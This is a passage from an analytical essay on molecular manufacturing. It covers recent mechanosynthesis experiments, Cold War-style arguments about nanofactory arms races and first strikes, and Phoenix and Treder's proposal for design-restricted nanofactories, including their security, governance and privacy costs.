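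Nobody was making the focused effort. Phoenix estimated that the whole field spent about $1 million a year, while the 2015 federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In 2003 he had written that molecular manufacturing would "surely become a priority within a few years". It did not, which partly explains why the forecast dates were missed.

The interviewees gave different reasons for the neglect. According to GiveWell's notes, Phoenix blamed scepticism and the leaders of mainstream nanotechnology, who feared that talk of dangerous machines would cost them their funding. Drexler blamed misunderstandings about what he had proposed. Jones thought that progress was slow mostly because the science is hard. Marblestone said that futurists had made catastrophe seem closer than it was, and that many scientists avoided the field to protect their careers.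 He was talking about the movement in general, but the remark also fits CRN, whose warnings of war within a decade gave young chemists a good reason to study something else.

A secret programme could make all these estimates wrong. Phoenix thought a government could run one without warning, since it would not need famous scientists whose absence people would notice. Marblestone thought outsiders would notice gaps in chemical shipments, budgets and researchers' time, and doubted that any government cared enough to try. He also expected secrecy to slow the work, because early research depends on lucky discoveries. No sign of such a programme has emerged.

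### The laboratory in 2025 and 2026

An open programme did emerge in Ottawa, at CBN Nano Technologies, a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes passports and currency. The Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, beginning with security features that forgers could not copy (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). This was far more than $1 million a year. The contributors include Freitas and Merkle, who had worked on the theory for more than two decades (Biostasis, *Mechanosynthesis*).

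The company works on mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pushing molecules into position. Scientists have moved atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes for more than three decades, but they seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so reactions are hard to repeat. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) scattered tall molecules over a silicon surface and used a probe with a flat, clean silicon end. Each molecule acts as a tip of known structure, and the end of the probe becomes the workpiece.

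The molecule is a rigid cage on three legs, with two carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a cap. A voltage knocks off the iodine and exposes the reactive carbon. The researchers then set the voltage to zero and move the probe closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until something happens. In 27 of 28 trials, the molecule pulled off a single hydrogen atom.

Building also requires adding atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first cleared two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot, then pressed the molecule against it, leaving the carbon pair behind. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also made four-carbon chains by attaching new pairs to ones already placed. One eight-carbon structure took four transfers, which succeeded in 93, 97,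 92 and 84 per cent of attempts. At those rates, all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

These experiments partly answer Smalley's objections. The tool needs no extra fingers to control the neighbouring atoms, although it accidentally removed a hydrogen atom from the surface in nine of 351 attempts. Stickiness is a real problem, but chemists can manage it. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often picked up a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the molecule as a tool for removing silicon, replacing the germanium with a carbon atom and shortening the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms.

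Jones's objections are mostly untested. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C, where atoms barely vibrate from heat. Blue and colleagues removed silicon at 77 kelvin, which is still about −196 °C. The experiments used no gears, bearings or other moving molecular parts that could wear or jam.

Current techniques are still very far from a nanofactory. Treder's standard for molecular manufacturing was one error in every billion to trillion operations, while the best of the four carbon transfers failed about once in 36 attempts. Even 163 consecutive successes are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Blue and colleagues could remove a stray silicon atom afterwards, so some errors are repairable, but they must first be found, and a single nanoblock in Phoenix's design has room for about 1.4 billion atoms. The machine doing the work is also a full-sized microscope,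 which by Phoenix's scaling argument can never produce much material.

Two decades after Phoenix called the first of his three milestones almost achieved, CBN is still working on it and has not reached the second, tools that can build more tools. Blue and colleagues describe their method as a prerequisite for eventual products. They all work or have worked for CBN, which hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data private, so they have no obvious motive to understate what it can do.

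Automation may speed up progress. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). This could save a great deal of skilled labour at the microscope, but it would not on its own produce a tool that can copy itself. 2033 looks very early for a nanofactory.

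### What a missed date shows

The missed dates refute CRN's claim that governments had to act at once. CRN also argued that if a country could double its weapons factories in hours or days, its rivals would have reason to panic. This security argument doesn't depend on when nanofactories are built, so the missed dates are not evidence for or against it, and it could be sound even if the technology takes another century.

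The delay weakens the case for CRN's belief that the technology was inevitable. In 2003 Phoenix had expected tools to improve and armies to want the technology. The tools improved, but more than a decade later he knew of almost no funding for the field. Whether armies did not see the advantage or judged the science too difficult, the pressure to build nanofactories was weaker than he had supposed. By 2014 he hoped that the threats might never materialise, since people had left many dangerous uses of biotechnology alone.

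It is harder to say when governments should start preparing. Marblestone suggested watching for signs of progress, such as three-dimensional construction, the use of cheaper and less pure raw materials, larger products and programmable miniature factories. A government that had done only that since 2003 would have lost nothing so far. But Phoenix thought an international administration might take more than a decade to set up, while a nanofactory might follow the first assembler in well under a year. If so, a government that waits for a working assembler will start at least nine years too late.

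## Why a nanofactory arms race was expected to be unstable

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland asked in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) what would happen if several armed states could all make weapons with machines that copy themselves. CRN considered this the best paper on the subject. A 1991 chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, had already described a scenario in which the technology arrived as a set of military systems, built during an arms race "with the quiet goal of preemptive use". Gubrud added an explanation of why such a race would be hard to stop, using two ideas from Cold War strategy.

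### Two kinds of stability

Arms-race stability means that surging ahead in building or developing weapons brings no large advantage. If a rival can match every increase, and a slightly larger force makes little difference, neither side has much reason to hurry, and a small mistake about what the other side is building does little harm.

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain much by striking or mobilising first. It matters once a confrontation has begun and leaders are considering whether to move forces forward, seize territory or attack. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the German physicist and disarmament researcher Jürgen Altmann described how it fails. If each side fears a successful surprise attack by the other, each has a reason to attack first, even if neither wanted a war.

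Gubrud expected a nanofactory arms race to be unstable because each side could gain an advantage by building more weapons or by striking first. The nuclear arms race became fairly stable in both respects, despite its size. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s at tens of thousands of weapons, but by then neither superpower could gain much from building a few thousand more or from firing first, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy it.

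### What a head start is worth

The argument that a nanofactory arms race would be unstable rests on arithmetic. Suppose a country's stock of factories doubles in a time T, and a rival starts the same process a time d later with the same number of factories. While both stocks are growing, the first country has 2^(d/T) times as many factories. Gubrud thought that advanced self-copying machinery might double in as little as 15 minutes. A rival that started an hour late would then be four doublings behind, and the first country would have 16 times as many factories.

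The fifteen-minute figure is a guess about a mature technology. The early nanofactory Phoenix designed would need nine to twelve hours to copy itself, or about five days if its assemblers worked at a tenth of the speed he assumed.

| Doubling time | Rival one hour late | One day late | One week late | 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | limit | limit | limit |
| 12 hours | 1.06 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16,384 to 1 | limit |
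| 5 days | 1.01 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

"Limit" means that the first country would run out of energy or materials before its lead grew that large. Slower factories do not remove the problem, but they give a rival more time to respond. If stocks double every 15 minutes, a rival that starts an hour late has only one-sixteenth as many factories as the first country. If they double every five days, a rival that starts a week late still has more than a third as many.

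Gubrud pointed out that equal technologies are unlikely. A difference in copying speed is worse than a late start, because the ratio between the two sides keeps growing instead of staying constant. If two countries begin at the same moment, but one country's factories double in number every nine hours and the other's every twelve, the faster country is ahead by four to one after three days and by 16 to one after six.

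Neither side could keep doubling its factories forever, and Gubrud thought that each might approach the limits of its matter and energy within hours. Suppose that each country has room for about a trillion factories, which takes 40 doublings from a single one. At 15 minutes per doubling, the first country reaches its limit in ten hours. A rival that started an hour later has a sixteenth as many factories at that point, but it keeps doubling and catches up an hour later. If one country has more resources, it will still end up with more factories, but its early start will no longer add to its lead.

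The danger is therefore greatest shortly before the second country reaches its limit, when a 16-to-1 lead might be enough to disarm it because the factories number in the billions, rather than 16 against one. The first country also has to switch from making factories to making weapons, and then deliver them. An airliner covers about 900 kilometres in an hour, so an hour's lead would be useful mainly against a neighbour or forces already close by. A lead of several weeks would be much easier to use, and is also more likely, since separate research programmes seldom finish on the same day.

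Energy is a different kind of limit because it restricts a country's daily output rather than its total stockpile. Phoenix estimated that manufacturing would take 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Even with this limit, a country that set aside 100 gigawatts could make about 9,600 tonnes a day, or nearly ten million one-kilogram drones. A rival with the same power supply that reached full output a day later would stay nearly ten million drones behind, although by the end of the leader's tenth day the ratio would be only ten to nine.

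In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann did not believe that a build-up could take only hours or days while the technology was new, because people would still be learning to use and improve it. Some weapons would also need iron, titanium or copper, which people would have to bring to the factory. He thought very fast growth was conceivable later, and did not rule out rapid early growth in a few kinds of weapon. The doubling argument is therefore weakest for the early period that CRN feared most, when governments would be least prepared.

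### Would anyone get far enough ahead?

Gubrud himself doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. He expected development costs to rise steeply for anyone who wanted the technology early, so even an expensive crash programme would gain only a few years. Other countries would be hurrying to catch up. He also thought democratic leaders would probably refuse to attack a large country that had not provoked them, even one without nuclear weapons. He thought countries would race mostly because they feared a rival might get a decisive lead, whether or not one ever did.

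This fits badly with his own arithmetic. If factories double every 12 hours, a few years is an enormous lead. The first country could reach its limits within a couple of months, while its rivals still had no nanofactories, so they would never enter the close race he described. His doubt therefore has to rest on nuclear deterrence and the caution of politicians. The United States set a precedent for such caution from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and a country with nanofactories might not be short of weapons.

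### Striking first at sea and in orbit

Crisis stability would be weakest where rival forces share the same space, with no border between them. Gubrud's main examples are the oceans and near-Earth orbit. During the Cold War, missile submarines discouraged surprise attack because nobody could find them all. Gubrud expected huge numbers of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine. Small armed machines from both sides would fill the sea, each within easy reach of its enemies.

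In such a place, an attacker can send every machine an encrypted order beforehand to strike at the same instant. The victims can warn one another only once the attack has begun, and no warning travels faster than light. Suppose two fleets in orbit carry lasers, with each weapon 10 kilometres from its target. A beam covers that distance in about 33 microseconds, while a warning takes a thousand times as long to cross a fleet 10,000 kilometres wide. The lasers would need extra time to burn through their targets, but the victim's whole fleet would be under attack during that time.

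Adding weapons makes this worse. In a fixed volume, the typical distance between neighbouring machines falls with the cube root of their number, so with a thousand times as many machines, shots have about a tenth as far to travel. Each side may build more machines to feel safer, but this also shortens the time in which it could lose them all.

A first strike could give as large an advantage as a long head start. If two fleets are equal and each attacking machine has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a different target, the attacker comes out ahead by five to one, which is more than it would gain by doubling production twice.

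However, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the attacker would be ahead by only five to four and would have started a war. Nobody would have tried these weapons in combat, and the enemy's would be secret. Gubrud criticised military planners who imagine that their future weapons will work "without a hitch", but a commander would have to assume nearly the same thing to order the strike Gubrud describes. A commander who trusted the simulations would be the most tempted to strike first.

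Land borders give a little more warning, since an attacker has to cross them. Gubrud expected missiles faster than today's to cut the warning time to minutes, but he did not expect it to keep shrinking towards zero as the forces grew. Altmann was more worried about machines already inside a country. It would have to fear that an enemy had hidden some in its command centres in peacetime. Because one self-copying machine could become many, finding just one might seem to justify a large response, so a false alarm could start a war.

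Much of the expected instability does not depend on nanofactories, so the fear of surprise attack at close quarters could be justified even if nobody builds one. In the 2005 report, Altmann reached similar conclusions about armed autonomous vehicles that needed only ordinary advances in electronics and materials. If rivals station these vehicles close together, both have reason to attack quickly, and one side's machines may mistake a harmless movement for an attack.

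### Could nanofactories undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to think that a country with nanofactories would hesitate. Even a badly outnumbered victim could destroy the attacker's cities if some of its warheads survived. Gubrud described several ways in which nanofactories might eventually make an attacker feel safe:

- Machines the size of insects could slip into a rival's territory and disable its weapons at an agreed moment.
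- Sensors in the sea could find the missile submarines.
- Factories could turn out small interceptors in almost any number to shoot down missiles.
- Digging machines could build deep shelters for everyone, with transport to empty the cities in a few hours.

Gubrud thought a country might build the shelters within days. That would alarm its rivals, who could reasonably take it for preparation for war.

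These measures would have to work extremely well. If sabotage stops 90% of a country's 1,000 warheads and interceptors stop 90% of the rest, ten still get through. Ten nuclear explosions might not kill a population in deep shelters, but they would destroy its largest cities. With 10,000 warheads, a hundred would get through. Altmann doubted that the interceptors or the shelters were plausible.

A threatened country could also build more warheads. Gubrud estimated that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945. He thought a country such as China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with conventional technology, and that the United States could produce hundreds of thousands. He could easily imagine millions being built with nanofactories. He also expected countries to consider weapons designed to spread radioactivity, since radiation damages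 very small machines. Deterrence might survive, but at a level he called "incomprehensibly more terrifying".

Gubrud concludes that deterrence will become obsolete, which is a stronger claim than his argument supports. Elsewhere in the paper he says that nuclear weapons will remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology is very refined, which seems more likely. A country could quickly make enormous numbers of missiles and drones from existing plans, but it would have to develop the sabotage machines and submarine hunters from scratch, without being able to test them against the real target. It would therefore probably gain overwhelming conventional strength well before it could reliably disarm a large nuclear power. Countries with few or no nuclear weapons would be in danger first.

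### CRN's comparison with nuclear weapons

CRN made the arms race central to its public case. In their 2008 chapter *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix were still warning of "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war".

According to Nanotechnology Now's press-kit page *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, weapons made with nanofactories would be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons and more practical to use. But a useful stockpile would be hard to maintain because the weapons would go out of date almost at once.

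Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, explained why a nanofactory build-up would be easier to hide than a nuclear one. A nuclear programme needs a huge research effort and a lot of industry, which other countries can track. A country with nanofactories could test designs cheaply and then make vast numbers of the best one overnight, so its neighbours would hardly be able to tell how strong it was about to become. Counting its weapons, as the superpowers counted each other's missile silos and bombers, would reveal little about what it would have a week later.

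Designs would be easier to hide than production. Phoenix's nanofactory would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, so a thousand of them would have to shed about 200 megawatts and would need a matching supply of electricity. A rival might notice that, but would be much less likely to notice a few factories in a basement and a computer full of tested designs. If the number of factories doubled every 12 hours, one could become a thousand in five days.

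Nuclear weapons are so destructive that leaders hesitate to use them at all. Ease of use matters because leaders would hesitate less to use a weapon that kills one general or disables one radar station.

If weapons go out of date in weeks, a country gains little by stockpiling them, which ought to slow the race. But a country that knows its lead will be brief also has a reason to strike before losing it. In 2003 Phoenix expected such a strike to lead either to one power ruling the world and denying the technology to everyone else, or to a series of increasingly destructive wars.

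Treder conceded that uncertainty about an enemy's strength could make leaders more cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to strike before the technology spread. He did not explain which effect would be stronger. His point about numbers is more persuasive. He expected many more countries to have nanofactories than have nuclear weapons, unless somebody contained the technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which makes 36 pairs of possible enemies, while thirty countries with nanofactories would make 435. Treder also feared coups and civil wars as rival groups within countries obtained nanofactories.

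### Would countries race at all?

Umbrello and Baum's *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) suggested that such fears might be overstated. Only ten of some 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. Countries improve their weapons all the time, usually without causing a war.

Umbrello and Baum also noted that armies have mostly been buying precise weapons with smaller explosions. If nanofactories made those weapons cheap, the United States and Russia might feel able to give up their nuclear weapons. That would remove the risk of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from a nuclear war blocks sunlight and harvests fail. They thought the greatest danger was that terrorists or rogue states could build powerful arsenals. They tentatively expected the military effects to be good overall, because few such groups want to cause global destruction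 and better surveillance might catch them.

The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear weapons are difficult and expensive to make and nanofactory weapons would be cheap. Gubrud thought cost and a lack of motive kept other countries from trying to match American military spending. Umbrello and Baum also leave out the speed of doubling, which was Gubrud's main reason for expecting this race to be different. A country can watch a rival's slow nuclear programme for years before deciding whether to copy it, but waiting is much riskier if being a week late means odds of thousands to one.

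Cheap precision weapons could also make nuclear forces more vulnerable to attack. Altmann expected that it would be strongly destabilising if conventional weapons became able to hit missile launchers and their command systems. Conventional weapons accurate enough to replace some of a country's nuclear weapons may also be able to destroy some of its rival's. Countries with the smallest arsenals would then have the most to fear from a surprise attack, and so would find it hardest to disarm.

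Drexler had hoped for an "active shield" of automated machines that would protect a country without threatening others. Altmann saw no reason to expect the defending machines to be better than the attacking ones, and warned that an enemy might reprogram them. Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that attack would be much easier than defence because a nanofactory could make so many kinds of weapon. Neither of them could test this. Historically, the advantage has sometimes gone to attack and sometimes to defence, and any new weapon could shift it. This uncertainty is itself destabilising, because a country cannot rely on a defence that might soon stop working.

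Friendly countries might race as well. Altmann thought that even military allies might not trust one another with a large lead, because the political situation could change while the lead remained. Even so, governments with nanofactories could choose, at least at first, not to build large numbers of weapons. Gubrud argued that countries could promise not to and let others check that they kept the promise.

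### Losing the ties of trade

Treder believed that the certainty of nuclear retaliation and countries' dependence on one another's trade had prevented a third world war, and that nanofactories would weaken both. A country that could make whatever it needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers and customers. He also expected nanofactories to destroy jobs and investments in industries such as steel, which was then worth more than $700 billion. He thought economic turmoil could lead to violence in China once other countries stopped buying its manufactured goods.

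Gubrud had made a similar argument eight years earlier, and added that nanofactories would give countries new territory to compete for. They would make it practical to mine and build in the oceans, Antarctica and space, where ownership is often unclear. This would happen just as trade declined and people without work looked for something to hope for. He thought disputes over this territory were the most likely to divide even friendly democracies.

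Trade does not reliably prevent war. The great powers of Europe traded heavily with one another in 1914 and went to war anyway. Self-sufficiency would also remove some reasons to fight, since a country that no longer needs foreign oil has less interest in controlling the places that produce it. Treder mentioned this possibility but thought the loss of common interests would matter more.

The loss of trade would also take time. Nanofactories might double in number within hours, but they could not replace a country's whole economy until people had designed the products, and countries would still trade designs, services and scarce materials. Most of today's trade would probably continue through the first months, when a sudden military lead would be most dangerous. Treder's argument is a more convincing reason to worry about the following decades, when governments might have to keep the peace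 with fewer common interests.

### Attacking before a rival has a nanofactory

The first strikes described so far are all aimed at weapons, but in 2014 Phoenix described one that would come earlier. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought a country might "devastate the tech base of another nation", or impose extremely intrusive surveillance on it, to keep it from developing molecular manufacturing at all. Defences might not stop weapons made in a nanofactory, and the possible attacks would change too quickly for anyone to rely on retaliation to prevent war. If so, a rival is easiest to deal with before it has a nanofactory.

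Because a stock of nanofactories would grow by doubling, a late starter's stock would be smallest at the beginning, and destroying one laboratory then could achieve as much as destroying millions of machines later. The threat of such an attack could make the race unstable years before anyone had a nanofactory. A country that expected one would hide its research, which would give its rivals more reason to suspect it. Surveillance would probably also depend on the threat of something worse, because few governments would otherwise let a rival inspect all their laboratories.

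Israel carried out this sort of attack in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor because it feared that Iraq would use it to build nuclear weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the reactor was one large building in a known place. Research on molecular manufacturing needs chemists, computers and microscopes, which any industrial country has in many places. To be sure of stopping it, an attacker would have to damage much of the country's science, and doing that to a nuclear power would risk nuclear retaliation. A smaller country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would be a more likely target.

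Phoenix had by then changed his mind about the safest way to develop the technology. He told GiveWell that open development by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project, because progress would be more gradual and one country would be less likely to get far ahead. The doubling formula supports him, because open research shortens the head start, d, and the doubling time, T, is longer if early factories are slow to copy themselves. Both changes reduce the advantage of starting first.

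## A factory that refuses unapproved designs

If many countries had nanofactories, no single country would have such a dangerous lead, but criminals and terrorists might get them as well. CRN's founders, Phoenix and Treder, looked for a way to spread the factories without spreading the weapons. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, they proposed a restricted nanofactory that would make only designs an outside authority had approved. It would be about the size of a microwave oven, and people could keep one at home.

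### Separating the factory from its products

An earlier study of nanotechnology policy had put the choices on a single scale, from a complete ban to no restrictions. Phoenix and Treder thought both ends were dangerous, because anyone could build weapons if there were no restrictions, and people would develop the technology in secret if there were too many. They instead treated who may have a factory and what it may make as separate questions. A government that strictly limits what factories make can be generous about who has one.

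The split works because a nanofactory can copy itself and make almost anything, while most of its products can do neither. Regulators could judge each product on its merits, much as the US Food and Drug Administration judges medicines. They could also approve the restricted factory for unlimited copying, since every copy would have the same restrictions. In a summary for Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix described the factory as "a convenient point for restricting unsafe use".

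Some products would still need tight control. Phoenix and Treder mentioned weapons, spying devices too small to notice, and anything capable of general molecular manufacturing, which would amount to an unrestricted nanofactory.

CRN wanted everyone to have a factory partly to prevent a black market. A month before the proposal came out, Phoenix (2002) argued in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* that people would demand nanofactories as soon as anyone could build one, and that if they could not get a legal one, they would buy an illegal one with no controls. He thought smuggling "would be impossible to prevent", because a small factory can make a bigger one, which can make thousands. He concluded that governments and companies should supply the whole population with legal factories that were as capable and flexible as possible. Phoenix and Treder added that this would discourage a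 second, independent development project, which would be easier and more dangerous than the first.

This would probably keep most people out of the black market. Somebody who wants a cheap bicycle has no reason to break the law if the legal factory makes good ones. But anyone who wants a banned weapon would still need an illegal factory, however good the legal one is, so the black market's remaining customers would be the most dangerous.

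### One request from start to finish

The simplest restricted factory would have a few safe designs built in and no way to add more. Phoenix and Treder thought this would be fairly reliable but not very useful, and an owner might still take the machine apart and reprogram it. They preferred to connect every factory to a central controller with a growing library of designs. Suppose that an inventor has designed a water pump:

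1. The inventor submits the design. Software checks its mechanical soundness, how much energy it holds and how much computing power it has. Human reviewers look at it if the software cannot settle the matter. Until they approve it, only the inventor can make the pump.
2. Once approved, the pump goes into a global catalogue, with the inventor's licence terms and a list of places where people may make it.
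3. A customer asks a factory for a pump. The factory contacts the controller for permission and confirms that it is connected to the real library.
4. The factory checks the design's cryptographic signature.
5. The limits attached to the design apply. The customer may have to pay, or be in a permitted country. For a medical tool, the customer may have to be a doctor.
6. The factory builds the pump if everything is in order, and otherwise refuses.
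7. The factory reports its status to the controller.

A cryptographic signature is a number that the library calculates from the design file with a secret key. The factory checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to produce one. If anyone alters the file, the check fails. Phoenix and Treder pointed out that smart cards and digital mobile phones already used similar techniques. A valid signature proves that the design came from the library unaltered, but the reviewers may still have been wrong to approve it.

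In the strictest version, the factory would need a continuous connection and would disable itself permanently if the connection dropped. That would make it hard to open a factory in private and study the lock. The machine could report any tampering as it happened, and Phoenix and Treder expected a failed attempt to lead to "immediate arrest". If someone found a security flaw, the operators could shut down every factory of that model remotely. A physical cable would also show where each factory was, so the controller could apply local law. The factories and their products could also contain tracking devices.

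Phoenix and Treder listed cheap emergency aid among the main benefits of nanofactories, but if factories permanently disabled themselves when their cables were cut, an earthquake could ruin every factory in the area just when people needed them most. The designers could let a factory wait a few days before disabling itself, but a thief who cut the cable would have the same few days to work on the lock.

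### Why the smallest block has a billion atoms

Phoenix and Treder wanted to leave inventors as free as possible. Their design software would let people combine ready-made blocks but not rearrange the atoms inside them. The smallest block would be 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms. A diamond block this size would be about 180 nanometres wide, several times smaller than a bacterium, and could hold a tiny motor or a computer. Phoenix and Treder argued that blocks of this size would be too big to manipulate molecules or take part in the chemistry of living things. A designer could therefore make almost anything except a new kind of nanofactory.

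The limit would leave designers much freedom. In the nanofactory that Phoenix designed later that year, the blocks are 200 nanometres wide and can each hold about 8,000 parts, compared with about 450 in a four-cylinder car engine. A product 10.5 cm wide contains 144 quadrillion blocks. Phoenix described four basic kinds: solid diamond, digital logic, motors, and mostly hollow frames. Designers would fill large regions with repeating patterns of blocks, so they would not have to place each one.

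Phoenix and Treder thought that even children could safely invent robots this way, and compared the software to Lego's robotics kits. Designers of more powerful products would need an engineering certificate, which any responsible adult could get. They thought the certificate did not have to keep out malicious engineers, because no engineer could get past the factory's programming and make an illicit assembler.

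But Phoenix's own design shows that the size limit is not enough. He chose 200 nanometres partly because a block that wide could hold Merkle's entire assembler. A billion-atom block is only slightly smaller, so the limit protects people only if none of the approved blocks contains an assembler. Phoenix and Treder made that a condition. The scheme's safety therefore depends much more on who controls the list of approved blocks than on block size.

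Large blocks could also form a machine that handles single atoms with a fine tip, as a scanning probe microscope does. By Phoenix's scaling argument, a machine 1,000 nanometres long would need about 28 hours to place its own mass, which is slow but fast enough to be dangerous. The approved blocks would therefore also have to lack any tip or surface that a designer could use to build with molecules.

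Phoenix and Treder wanted careful control, even at the design stage, of any product that could manipulate chemicals or work mechanically at the nanometre scale. This is a sensible precaution, but it would apply to many medical devices, so inventors would have less freedom to work on some of the most valuable products.

### What a single breach would do

Phoenix and Treder knew the lock had to be extremely hard to break, because anyone who could make one unapproved product could make an unrestricted nanofactory and hand out copies of it. They still concluded that the control system could be made "virtually unbreakable".

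That is a very demanding standard. If there are 100 million factories, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being breached in any year, the chance of at least one breach within ten years is about 63 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, each factory's yearly risk would have to be about one in 100 billion. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but factories of the same model would share the same flaws, so one skilled person who found a flaw could open them all.

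Remote shutdown would help if the operators learned of the flaw before anyone used it. It would not stop an unrestricted copy, which could be built without the lock or the connection. The police would have only four or five days to find that copy before there were a thousand of them.

The amount of electricity needed might give them more time. Phoenix estimated that an eight-kilogram factory would take 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make. Somebody drawing 10 kilowatts at home would need more than eight days for each copy, and making a thousand would take two million kilowatt-hours, which an electricity company might well notice. Better factories would be easier to hide. In the 2002 paper, Phoenix imagined a two-pound machine that could process enough methanol for a copy in about an hour, at a cost of less than a dollar.

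Freitas and Merkle describe other ways to make self-copying machines safe. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine does not store its own blueprint and has to receive instructions from outside. In a "vitamin architecture", it needs an ingredient that it cannot make. CRN's controller resembles the first. A vitamin would be a useful second barrier, since someone who had broken the lock would still have to find the ingredient. But criminals could smuggle the ingredient, and honest owners could no longer run their factories on cheap chemicals alone.

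### Cascio's comparison with copy protection

Phoenix and Treder had expected the film and music industries to use the same cryptographic methods to stop illegal copying. When Cascio interviewed them, he cited copy protection as an argument against controls on nanofactories. It stops ordinary people from giving a film to a friend or making a legitimate backup, but does little to stop professional pirates, who sell thousands of copies. Cascio expected controls on nanofactories to be marginally effective at best, and to drive the worst uses underground while preventing law-abiding people from doing useful and mostly harmless things.

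CRN replied that it was too early to dismiss all regulation from above, because people could do so many kinds of harm with a nanofactory. Treder and Phoenix agreed that regulation would mean losing a lot of benefits. They wanted what the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up the dangerous uses of a technology and keeping the rest. They admitted that this would be difficult with a machine that can make almost anything, but thought that blanket permission and blanket restriction would both be far too damaging and risky.

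This explains why CRN wanted controls, but not why they might work better than copy protection. One reason is that a film has to appear on a screen, where a pirate can record it, while a factory can check a signature without containing the library's secret key. Another is that pirates can work on a disc for as long as they like, while a connected factory would report them.

Failure would matter much more for a nanofactory's lock than for a film's copy protection. A film studio can make a good profit if copy protection stops nine people in ten, but one unrestricted nanofactory could make enough copies of itself to supply everybody who wanted one. CRN's lock would therefore have to work far better than copy protection ever has, against governments as well as criminals.

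In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder warned that attempts at control might create a black market that was "almost impossible to stop", because small nanofactories would be easy to smuggle and just as dangerous as large ones. CRN told Cascio that governments could easily outlaw unrestricted manufacturing but would find it much harder to prevent. Banning nanofactory ownership would require strict worldwide enforcement, which CRN called "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive". Outlawing unrestricted manufacturing without preventing it would almost certainly be bad policy, though CRN expected governments to try.

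Supplying legal factories is a better plan than a ban, but it works only if there are very few illegal ones. If unrestricted factories became common, criminals could make whatever they wanted while everyone else was still limited to approved designs.

### Who approves the designs?

Phoenix and Treder were more confident about the lock than about the people who would approve designs. They hoped software could handle many products, leaving people to concentrate on the few that were risky. "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might," Treder said when CRN announced Phoenix's nanofactory design.

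Software can measure how much energy a product holds, but it cannot easily predict how somebody will use the product. A small drone could deliver medicine or poison with the same motor, frame and computer, and its owner could change its software later. Phoenix's products could unfold and rearrange themselves after leaving the factory, so reviewers would have to consider every form a product could take.

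Quantity is another difficulty. Phoenix and Treder compared dangerous products with cars, knives and nail guns, which societies already know how to regulate. But they also wanted to let people make approved products in any quantity. A drone approved as a tool might become part of an air force if someone made 100,000 of them. Every request would go through the controller, so it could limit the numbers, but the reviewers would have to decide how many of each product one person may reasonably own.

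The reviewers might also be too strict. CRN told Cascio that companies seeking monopolies and security agencies worried about unrestricted manufacturing would probably oppose free designs. It pointed out that legal restrictions had already made life-saving medicines artificially scarce. Similar limits on nanofactories, whether for military secrecy, needless safety rules or intellectual property, could lead to millions of unnecessary deaths.

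The scheme makes this worse by using one lock both to enforce safety and to collect payment. Someone who only wants a free copy of an expensive tool would have to break the same lock as someone who wants a weapon, so many more people would look for flaws, most of them meaning no great harm. Phoenix saw part of the problem in 2002, when he argued that some products should cost only their materials because any extra charge would encourage illicit factories. A safer system would let people make unlicensed copies of harmless products and leave the designs' owners to sue them.

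Whoever ran the controller would have enormous power. CRN wanted an international administration to oversee it, but a corrupt official could approve a weapon without having to break into any factory. The operators could also shut down the factories of a town or a political party, which would be a severe punishment if people had come to depend on nanofactories for most of what they needed.

### The cost in privacy

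The controller would know what each factory made, where and when, and often who had asked for it. Tracking devices could then follow the products. Phoenix and Treder presented tracking as a way to deter misuse, but the system would record nearly everything people owned.

CRN did not think that leaving nanofactories uncontrolled would protect privacy. Treder and Phoenix told Cascio that if the technology spread, weapons would be easy to make, people would be harder to hold accountable, and policing could be very difficult "without substantial weakening of civil rights and even human rights". In 2002, Phoenix had expected nanotechnology police to need broad powers to use force against "random people or property", and thought it crucial that the police be incorruptible.

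A working lock might spare people some of those searches, since the police could watch the factories instead of every home. But the police could not be sure the lock worked. They would still have to look for factories not connected to the controller, so people might face both the searches and the record of their belongings.

### Open designs and better defences

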